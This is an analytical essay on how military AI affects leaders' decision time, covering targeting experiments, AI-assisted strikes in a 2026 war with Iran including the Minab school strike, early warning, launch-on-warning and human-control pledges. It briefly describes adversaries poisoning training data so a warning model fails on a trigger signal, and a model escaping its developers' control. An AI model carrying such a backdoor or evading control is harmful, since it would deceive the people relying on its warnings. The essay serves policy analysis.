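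The Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) notes that much of the July experiment is classified, so outsiders can't settle the matter. The claim that the tools give days of warning is plausible for slow preparations that show up in images, but the public evidence for it consists of one unpublished test by the command that wanted the tools.

A reporter at the briefing asked whether such a system could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, with worried officials reading hostile plans into every alert. VanHerck thought the opposite. He said commanders who get information late can only react and may feel forced to escalate, while those who get it early can pick up the phone or move forces into position to deter an attack.

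A rival would see those two responses very differently. A phone call a week before a possible attack does little harm if the alert was false. Moving ships and aircraft because a parking lot is full could prompt the rival to begin the mobilization that the software was meant to detect, especially since the rival may have similar software monitoring American bases.

### From early warning to faster targeting

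In 2022 the Pentagon moved the experiments from VanHerck's command to its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which relaunched them in January 2023 (Dietlin, *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments*, 2023). They have since run about every 90 days. DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025) reports that the thirteenth ended in the spring of 2025, and that officials credited its generative AI tools with "shortening decision-loops" but gave no figures.

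US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told congressional auditors that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from one of the experiments in the series (GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025)). An Army corps that runs its own experiments said its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in one operation and might reach 5,000 with more advanced AI. For a team working around the clock, that would be a change from one target every 26 minutes to one every 17 seconds. Several people can work in parallel, but 5,000 targets a day would still leave little time to question any of them.

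One other result is closer to what the optimists hope for. CENTCOM's planners used to collect information from operations and logistics staffs separately and combine it in slides. Now that the operations and logistics systems are connected, planners can see at once whether supply problems would delay a proposed plan, and change the plan if so.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this gave a senior leader more time. GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress toward its goals for faster command and control. GAO recommended creating one and lists that recommendation as open. Staffs tend to improve what they count, and targets are much easier to count than hours of deliberation.

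### The war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military relied on the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Israel also used Maven, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).

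O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, an average of about 430 a day. CENTCOM alone had hit 5,500 by 11 March. By July its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

How long people spent reviewing each target is much less clear. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check the intelligence, but gave no figure. Nor can the review time be inferred from the pace of the strikes, because planners had been developing targets in Iran for years and the first day's thousand targets did not all have to be reviewed that day. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a report that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before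 the attack, which would have left less time to recheck old entries.

### What happened at Minab

On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Other counts range from about 150 to 175.

Within two weeks, a preliminary American military inquiry found that the United States had carried out the strike (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026)). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists, especially for an investigation Bloomberg published in September.

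According to a Chinese summary of that American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), intelligence staff had classed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the underlying intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for that data or for identifying gaps in it. If both accounts are accurate, some staff believed the data had been checked when neither a person nor the software had checked it. This is the kind of automation bias that the experiment with West Point cadets left out.

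EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said he believed a person made the final decision. Both accounts could be true, but Petraeus was giving his opinion, and AI's exact role remains unresolved because the inquiry has not been published.

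Some coverage goes further than the evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) blames AI in its headline, but the article lists old intelligence, old images and staff cuts alongside overreliance on AI. The outdated entry was a human error from years before. The software may have led from that entry to a strike faster, without the hours people would once have spent on the file, when they might have looked at a recent photograph.

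They might also have missed it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, with no AI involved. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. But that crew thought an aircraft was about to attack them. The building in Minab could not move, and the United States and Israel had chosen the date of the war.

Software should also be good at catching this kind of mistake. The 2021 experiment used AI to detect changes in a site's appearance or activity. The same technique, applied to the military's own target list, could have flagged a military compound where a soccer field had appeared. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that after the strike, CENTCOM tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

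### More checking or more strikes

A staff can use the hours that AI saves to check each target more carefully or to process more targets. In an invented example, analysts have a total of 1,000 working hours a day. Reviewing a target by hand takes two hours, and AI cuts the routine part of the work to 12 minutes.

| How the staff use AI | Targets per day | Time per target | Time left for extra checks |
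|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 500 | 2 hours | None |
| Same number of targets | 500 | 2 hours | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| Five times as many | 2,500 | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Ten times as many | 5,000 | 12 minutes | None |

CENTCOM's tenfold increase would match the last row if its staff didn't grow and its tools saved about this much time. The outcome in that row could be worse for civilians even if AI made each review more accurate. If analysts reviewing 500 targets a day by hand get 1% wrong, they make five mistakes a day. If they reviewed 5,000 a day with AI at half that error rate, they would make 25.

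The evidence from Iran suggests that most of the saved time went into more strikes, at least at first. There were a huge number of targets, Feldstein describes the reviews as very short, and CENTCOM expanded its use of AI for checking only after the school strike. This isn't certain, because the evidence doesn't include review times from before and after Maven. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, and so don't get them. He added that militaries can't know whether their tools are making things better or worse if they don't assess their strikes afterward.

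There were military reasons to hurry. A missile launcher may fire or move within the hour, and a slower campaign would have given Iran more chances to hit back. These reasons are much weaker for buildings. At half the pace, striking the first 13,000 targets would have taken two months instead of one, leaving twice as much time to review each.

There is also little evidence that faster targeting helped leaders make better decisions. Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react, but almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein thinks leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for progress toward victory, and targeting software doesn't address whether strikes bring victory closer.

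Minab also shows that establishing the facts quickly may do little to change what the other side believes. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. More than four months later, the government had not directly accepted blame. In a crisis short of war, a prompt admission could persuade a rival that a strike was an accident, but leaders would have to be willing to make it, even if software established the facts within hours.

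### Ukraine: months of warning

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a good test of what early warning can achieve, because the United States had far more warning than anyone has promised from an AI system. In early November 2021, after American intelligence detected a new Russian build-up, President Biden sent the director of the CIA to Moscow to warn against an invasion. Russia invaded 114 days later, on 24 February 2022.

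VanHerck had used an earlier Russian build-up on Ukraine's border to argue for AI. In July 2021, he asked Breaking Defense to imagine what diplomats could have done if the United States had learned of that spring's troop movements three days sooner. The following winter, diplomats had almost four months. They held talks with Russia, threatened sanctions and published intelligence about its plans, but Russia still invaded.

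More time could not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine because Vladimir Putin was not responding to a false alarm or to a deadline that someone else had set. His decision resembles Vienna's in July 1914 more than Petrov's in 1983. French and German officials could also see the troops on the border, but many of them doubted until very late that Putin would use them. Software that counted tanks faster would not have settled the disagreement about what Putin intended to do with them.

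The warning still gave Western governments time to prepare sanctions and send weapons, and Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and air defenses shortly before the first missiles landed. Russian claims that Ukraine was the aggressor also fooled fewer people than they might have without it.

AI's role in the Ukraine warning is uncertain. Two months after the invasion, VanHerck told the Defense Writers Group (2022) that he did not have the AI he needed to give the president and other leaders decision space. He was speaking only of his own commands, and other agencies may have had better tools. But his answer is a reason not to credit the software he had demonstrated the summer before with the warning.

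### India and Pakistan: four days in May

The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 moved much faster. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and their missiles can reach each other's territory within minutes. The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir early on 7 May, and the two sides fought with aircraft, drones and missiles until a ceasefire on 10 May.

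India took 15 days to respond to the attack, and only its own plans and public anger determined the date. On 30 April, Pakistan's information minister said there was credible intelligence that India would strike within 24 to 36 hours. India struck a week later. If Pakistan had acted on the prediction by attacking first, it would have started the fighting at a time when India might still have held back. A prediction that is right about the event but wrong about the date can be more dangerous than a vague one, and software that attached a precise time to its forecast would increase this danger.

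Once the fighting began, each round of strikes led to a larger one. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters, and Pakistan fired back. That afternoon, the two countries' heads of military operations spoke by telephone and agreed to a ceasefire, which took effect less than an hour and a half later. American officials had been calling both governments, though India denies that they mediated.

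The public record does not document a role for AI in the decisions to start or stop, so the conflict offers evidence about the value of time but not about the effects of AI. Time mattered most in the pauses between rounds of strikes, when each government could see what the other had done and foreign officials could reach both. A staff that could plan the next round in minutes could have eliminated those pauses. It could also have given its leaders more time to think during each pause, if they had been willing to hold the finished plan and wait.

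### What commanders mean by "decision space"

American nuclear commanders often say that AI will give leaders more "decision space". Cotton, the former head of Strategic Command, said this in 2024 and added that AI must never make the decisions itself (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024)). He was describing a purpose and cited no test in which AI had saved a president time. He also called for research into how errors might cascade from one model to another or behave unexpectedly.

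Cotton expected better AI to allow closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities, which he thought would strengthen deterrence. But closer integration could also worsen the danger that Horowitz sees in command networks shared by conventional and nuclear forces.

VanHerck's remarks in 2022 come closer to reporting results, but they were mostly about what his command lacked. He said hypersonic missiles could maneuver around the radars built to detect ballistic missiles, so his command might not see them coming. AI cannot interpret a signal that no sensor has picked up. To gain time, he wanted radars that could see over the horizon and satellites to track hypersonic weapons. He also credited AI with getting more information from existing sensors. In another test on an event whose outcome the analysts already knew, his staff had reanalyzed data from 2015, when a man landed a gyrocopter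 on the lawn of the US Capitol. No single radar had tracked the whole flight, but the combined data showed it.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, uses "decision space" in a second sense, as something rivals compete for, which has little to do with giving a president time to think. A military with better AI could limit an opponent's choices and commit forces so quickly that politicians would have fewer chances to intervene. Annett, a research fellow at the National Defense University, was giving a personal view rather than official policy, and also wants human authority built into such systems.

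Cotton's version of "decision advantage" gives one government more minutes without necessarily taking any from another, while Annett's takes them from the opponent. A nuclear-armed opponent that expects to lose its time to deliberate has reason to automate its response or to move first. A foreign government that hears American officers promise "decision advantage" can't easily tell which version they are building.

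## Design and policy choices that decide the outcome

Faster analysis gives a president more time to decide only if officials reserve the saved minutes for that decision. They decide which jobs the software does, who checks its work and how soon the war plans require an order. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from past accidents and simple arithmetic, because hardly anyone has tested one design against another.

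### Software that reports and software that recommends

SIPRI separates the risks of decision-support software by whether the software describes, predicts or recommends. Software that describes a launch and predicts where the missile will land shortens the assessment, so the president has more time to decide. A recommendation comes after the assessment, and the president and advisers must use some of that time to read and argue about it.

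Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear weapons at the State Department and later at the White House, makes a similar distinction in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He thinks keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether would be a serious mistake because it will help so much with warning, but he wants the president to keep the decision to use the weapons. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), the space policy specialist Sarah Mineiro argued that machines should identify missiles and calculate their flight paths so that people have longer to consider the consequences of a response.

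Her opponent, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considered AI too unreliable for any part of nuclear decision-making, partly because no model has been trained on a real attack. This is a good reason not to let software confirm an attack by itself, but a weaker reason not to use it to look for innocent explanations, such as a falling rocket body, because a person can check those explanations.

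Reporting is also hard to separate from recommending. SIPRI points out that layout and wording can push a leader toward escalation even if the software recommends nothing. The message "five missiles inbound" will probably affect a leader differently from "five heat signals, no radar track yet", though both could describe the 1983 alarm.

Officials who want recommendations from AI have a fair point, because ten minutes to decide does not help a president much if there are no options to choose from. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that AI could also point out targets that no longer matter or no longer exist, which people would struggle to track during a nuclear war. Nobody would have time to find the flaw in a bad recommendation during a missile attack, but staffs can get much of the benefit by working out options with AI before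 a crisis, or during one that lasts for days.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Each sensor needs its own detector to keep its errors independent, and the crew needs to see every result. Running a simple rule-based detector beside a neural network, which learns patterns from data, would also give the crew a check with different faults. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, explains that a rule-based system follows the same logic every time, while it is hard to tell how a neural network reached its answer.

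Officials can avoid most of the delay from conflicting results by deciding in peacetime how to interpret them. For example, they could agree to treat an alarm as unconfirmed until a second type of sensor, such as radar, also detects an attack, and not to ask the president for a launch order before then. An enemy that learned of this rule might try to jam or destroy the radars. But an attack on the radars would be strong evidence of war, and a state with missiles safely at sea could still retaliate after half an hour in doubt.

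Uncertainty is harder to display well. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that AI models often give a confidence score, which users can easily misread. In the earlier false-alarm example, the detector caught 99% of attacks, but an alarm had only about a 1% chance of being real in ordinary times and about a 50% chance in a severe crisis. A display could show both the 1% and the 50% figures. A president might find the range frustrating, but it is less misleading than "99% accurate" and gives a good reason to wait for another sensor.

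### A second look before irreversible steps

SIPRI suggests several layers of human authorization before any use of nuclear weapons. A second review takes decision time but reduces the chance of a mistake. Suppose one officer wrongly accepts a false alarm one time in ten, and a second officer, equally fallible but working from different data, needs three minutes to check. Both would accept the same false alarm only one time in a hundred.

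A three-minute check by a second officer seems worthwhile if the president has 17 minutes to decide. In the case of a submarine missile with clear data, where AI raised decision time from two minutes to four, the check would leave only one minute. If both officers look at the same screen, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the check may achieve very little.

A second review can also come from a second person who must consent to the launch. According to SIPRI, France, Russia and the United States leave the decision to one leader, while China may require a collective body to decide. Requiring a second person's consent would guard against a rash or deceived leader, but an enemy could then block retaliation by killing or cutting off either person. One way around this is to require the second consent only before a nuclear weapon has landed, while the attack might still be a false alarm.

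Commanders can take reversible steps while a warning is being checked, as Strategic Air Command did in June 1980 when it had its crews start their engines. A rule that slowed only irreversible steps would let commanders protect their forces in that time, though a rival might misread the preparations. On a conventional battlefield, the rule might briefly delay automated fire, like the five-second pause in futures trading.

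The review also has to come at the right point. Vaddi imagines a president, perhaps 30 years from now, approving a single strike option. Autonomous weapons already near the enemy would then hit their targets without further approval. The United States has no such nuclear weapons today. If it did, a president would still decide whether to strike, but nobody would review the individual strikes.

### Training people and retesting models

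Training lets people question the software before a crisis, which saves decision time later. The West Point cadets' results are encouraging, though training may not explain them. Scharre describes a failure in 2003, when the highly automated Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were nominally in control of the system, but he says they did not understand it.

Testing warning software thoroughly takes a very large number of cases. To be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, engineers need it to handle *n* harmless events without a single false alarm, where

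0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ about 3,000.

At 100 suspicious events a year, gathering 3,000 would take 30 years. Simulations could supply that many much faster, but engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the model. An air force might therefore do better to keep one version in service for years and run newer versions beside it without letting them raise alarms, although this would delay improvements.

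Tests also cannot find every fault. Scharre warns that an adversary could tamper with the training data so that a model works normally until a particular signal triggers the fault. A second detector, built by a different team from different data, offers some protection. Realistic drills need equipment separate from the live warning system, as NORAD learned in 1979.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* offers some reassurance that armed forces will adopt AI cautiously. They want their systems to work, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. They may become less cautious if a rival seems to be moving faster.

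### Giving up launch on warning

In the earlier examples, AI that halved the assessment time gave the president two to four more minutes. A president who planned to wait until after the warheads had landed would have hours or days to decide, which is more than any improvement in warning software could add.

Some nuclear states already work this way. SIPRI says that Russia and the United States can launch on warning within minutes, and that France has neither the policy nor the capability to do so. China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. SIPRI expects these slower postures to reduce the risk that mistakes made worse by decision-support systems will lead to nuclear escalation. But France has no land-based missiles to lose, so it risks less by waiting. China's posture may be changing, since the Pentagon has reported for several years that China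 is working toward launching some of its missiles on warning.

Waiting makes sense only if the leader can still give an order afterward. Mineiro describes a "thin line" of command systems that must keep working through a first strike and the response to it. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, warns that replacing old analog equipment with digital networks opens new ways to attack American nuclear command, though it could also make the system faster and more resilient. Money spent on the thin line might add more decision time than money spent on detection, because a president who doubts that a later order will get through has a reason to give it early.

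### Why some planners keep the option

Planners who want to keep launch on warning argue mainly that it deters attack, because an enemy has less reason to strike missile silos that may be empty when its warheads arrive. A first strike might also kill the president or cut communications with the submarines. Russia keeps more of its force on land than the United States does, so it has more to lose by waiting. Nobody can promise that submarines will stay hidden for as long as the current designs remain in service.

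Let *V* be what a state would lose by waiting through a real attack instead of launching, and *C* what it would lose by launching on a false alarm. Launching is the better choice only if the chance that the attack is real is greater than

*C* / (*C* + *V*).

If a mistaken launch is 10 times as bad as waiting through a real attack, leaders should be at least 91% sure before they launch. If the state has secure submarines, waiting would do it less harm, so a mistaken launch might be 100 times as bad as waiting. Leaders should then be 99% sure.

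The table shows how sure they could be of an attack when two sensors both report one. It uses the error rates and the odds of an attack from the false-alarm example.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance the attack is real, ordinary times | Chance the attack is real, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 16% | 95% |

In ordinary times, even fully independent sensors only just reach the lower threshold. In a severe crisis, all three rows pass it, which supports the planners, who mostly worry about an attack during a crisis. But for a state with secure submarines, a common cause behind only 1% of false alarms keeps the result below 99%. These numbers are invented, and a frightened government would probably overestimate the odds of an attack. The example still shows that secure forces reduce the pressure to launch, even with the same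 sensors, because they raise the level of certainty that a launch requires.

Brown and Lewis propose a compromise in which leaders keep the option to launch at once but plan to wait. Rehearsing the wait in exercises might break the habit of launching at once, and because the option remained, an enemy still couldn't count on finding the missiles in their silos. But the extra time would depend on leaders following their own instructions when they were most afraid.

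### What states have promised

Governments have made several promises about military AI, and experts have proposed more. Few of them would change the time budget.

| Measure | Standing in early December 2026 | Part of the time budget it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement on human control, 2024 | A political statement, not a formal agreement | None directly |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, 2026 | Described by a US official, with no public rules | None directly |
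| US defense act for fiscal year 2025 | Includes a statement of policy | None directly |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Voluntary, with about 60 states | Assessment, through better testing |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026, but procedures not public | Assessment |
| US–Russian center for warning data | Agreed in 2000, but never opened | Detection and assessment |
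| Autonomous Incidents Agreement | A proposal | Assessment |

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted a public declaration until then. Vaddi considers it a win that both governments published the same sentence, but would not call it an agreement.

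The United States had made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which said that a person would take part in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and assessment. McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he suggested such a promise in 2021, Pentagon officials found the idea odd. Britain and France adopted versions of the US promise later in 2022. SIPRI finds that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over nuclear use. Messmer suggests extending the Biden–Xi commitment to all nine, or asking each to make its own statement.

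Hays quotes section 1638 of the American defense act for fiscal year 2025, which states as policy that the use of AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. The quoted passage does not specify how long a president should have to decide. General Cotton repeated the 2022 promise to Congress in March 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office.

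After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. An agreement limited to major operations would leave out most drone attacks, including those that might start a cascade. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

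The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers far more than nuclear weapons and calls for testing and training. According to Horowitz, sixty states have endorsed it. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in 2024 and another on AI in nuclear command in 2025, but its resolutions do not bind states.

### Why human control does not protect decision time

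These promises are mostly about who decides, so a government could keep them all and still leave its president only thirty seconds to make a decision. An officer who glanced at a summary and passed it on would arguably satisfy even the broad American version. SIPRI argues that decision-support systems raise nuclear risk more by undermining the conditions people need to use their judgment than by removing people. The Patriot operators of 2003 were formally in control but lacked those conditions.

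A rival's AI can also shorten the time leaders have to decide, even if both sides keep their promises to leave people in charge of their nuclear weapons. If the rival's automated conventional forces threaten to destroy a state's command network within an hour, that state's president has less than an hour to decide.

To protect decision time, a pledge would have to mention time, for example by committing states not to launch within a set number of hours of a warning. The United States and Russia would probably refuse, because this would amount to giving up launch on warning. A smaller step would be to promise that people will check the sensor data themselves before passing on a warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions agreements on human involvement in early warning as a possible shared interest of the United States and China.

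The existing pledges are still worth having because they rule out the automated nuclear threats that British citizens found believable in experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz. They also leave room for a person to doubt a machine's warning, as Petrov did.

### How far anyone could check a pledge

Vaddi says that to check a promise of human control, each country would have to understand how the other's armed forces use AI, which both keep secret. Inspectors could confirm that a person sits at a console but not how often that person overrules the software, and the software could change after the inspectors left. Giving them the code would reveal more, but it might also show a rival how to deceive the warning system. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in arms control generally.

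Forces are easier to observe than software. Inspectors could count warheads in storage, and satellites can detect bombers on a runway or mobile launchers outside their bases, so a state could show, at least roughly, that it was unable to launch quickly. The compromise that keeps launch on warning as an option would be much harder to verify, because a state could not show that its president had secretly ordered the military to wait.

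States may keep a promise not to let machines launch nuclear weapons, even if no one can verify it, when keeping it suits them anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that leaders want to avoid committing themselves in advance, which is a good reason not to let a machine make that decision. This motive is weakest in governments that expect to lose their leaders in the first minutes of a war or want to frighten a rival, and these governments are the most likely to break the promise.

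### Hotlines and shared warnings

A government that sees a rival's drone or missile behave strangely can assess the incident faster by asking the rival whether it was deliberate. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* proposed in May 2026 that the United States and China discuss an AI hotline and how to handle AI errors during escalation. That month, after Trump visited Beijing, China announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

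In September, the US and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks in November. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

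Bessent described the AI channel as a way for each country to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That might help if a model escaped its developers' control and attacked foreign computers. The military crisis line would probably matter more in a clash between drones or after a doubtful missile warning.

Neither line helps if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, the United States prefers to use such contacts to go straight to specific issues, while China wants to address the broader relationship first. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis.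 Officials who already exchange routine messages are more likely to pick up the phone. CNAS (2026) similarly wanted to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could deal with the details.

Even a prompt answer may leave much doubt, because a government that had launched a surprise attack would also deny it. A denial is more believable after a single odd event than during a large attack, and even more so if the other side can check it against its own sensors.

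Shared warning data could provide such a check. Around New Year's Day 2000, Russian officers joined American officers in Colorado to watch for missile launches, in case computer faults caused a false alarm. That June, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a permanent center in Moscow, but it never opened. Russia might gain the most from such a center today, because it has so few working warning satellites. Russia would have little reason to trust American data during an American attack, so the data would be more useful for recognizing a third country's launch, such as the Norwegian rocket of 1995.

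### An agreement on autonomous incidents

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum where states would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. Its model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules to prevent collisions and provocations and agreed to meet every year to review them. The new forum could build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents.

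Suppose an autonomous patrol boat rams a foreign warship. If the warship's government already knew that such boats sometimes misjudge distances, it could consider an accident within minutes. Otherwise, its staff might spend hours looking for a motive. The forum might also soften the reaction Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found in their survey, in which experts thought an accident deserved more retaliation if AI was involved.

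A state could abuse the forum by calling a deliberate attack a malfunction. It could not do so often, because the other side would have a record of the state's earlier excuses and could demand that it withdraw the supposedly faulty system. A bigger obstacle is that few armed forces will want to describe their weapons' weaknesses to a rival that could exploit them. Sharing general rules of behavior, such as how close an uncrewed boat may come to another ship, would reveal much less than sharing test results.

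Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, launched a project in November to look for measures of this kind that China might accept. Prospects for traditional arms control treaties are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February without a successor, and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without an agreed document. Perry World House thinks agreement on AI may be easier to reach because governments already worry about it, and because commercial testing standards are partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programs.

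It also rejects the objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. This argument is probably true of nuclear command, where equipment lasts for decades, but it is less convincing for conventional targeting, where CENTCOM reported a tenfold increase in speed after adopting tools from a single series of experiments.
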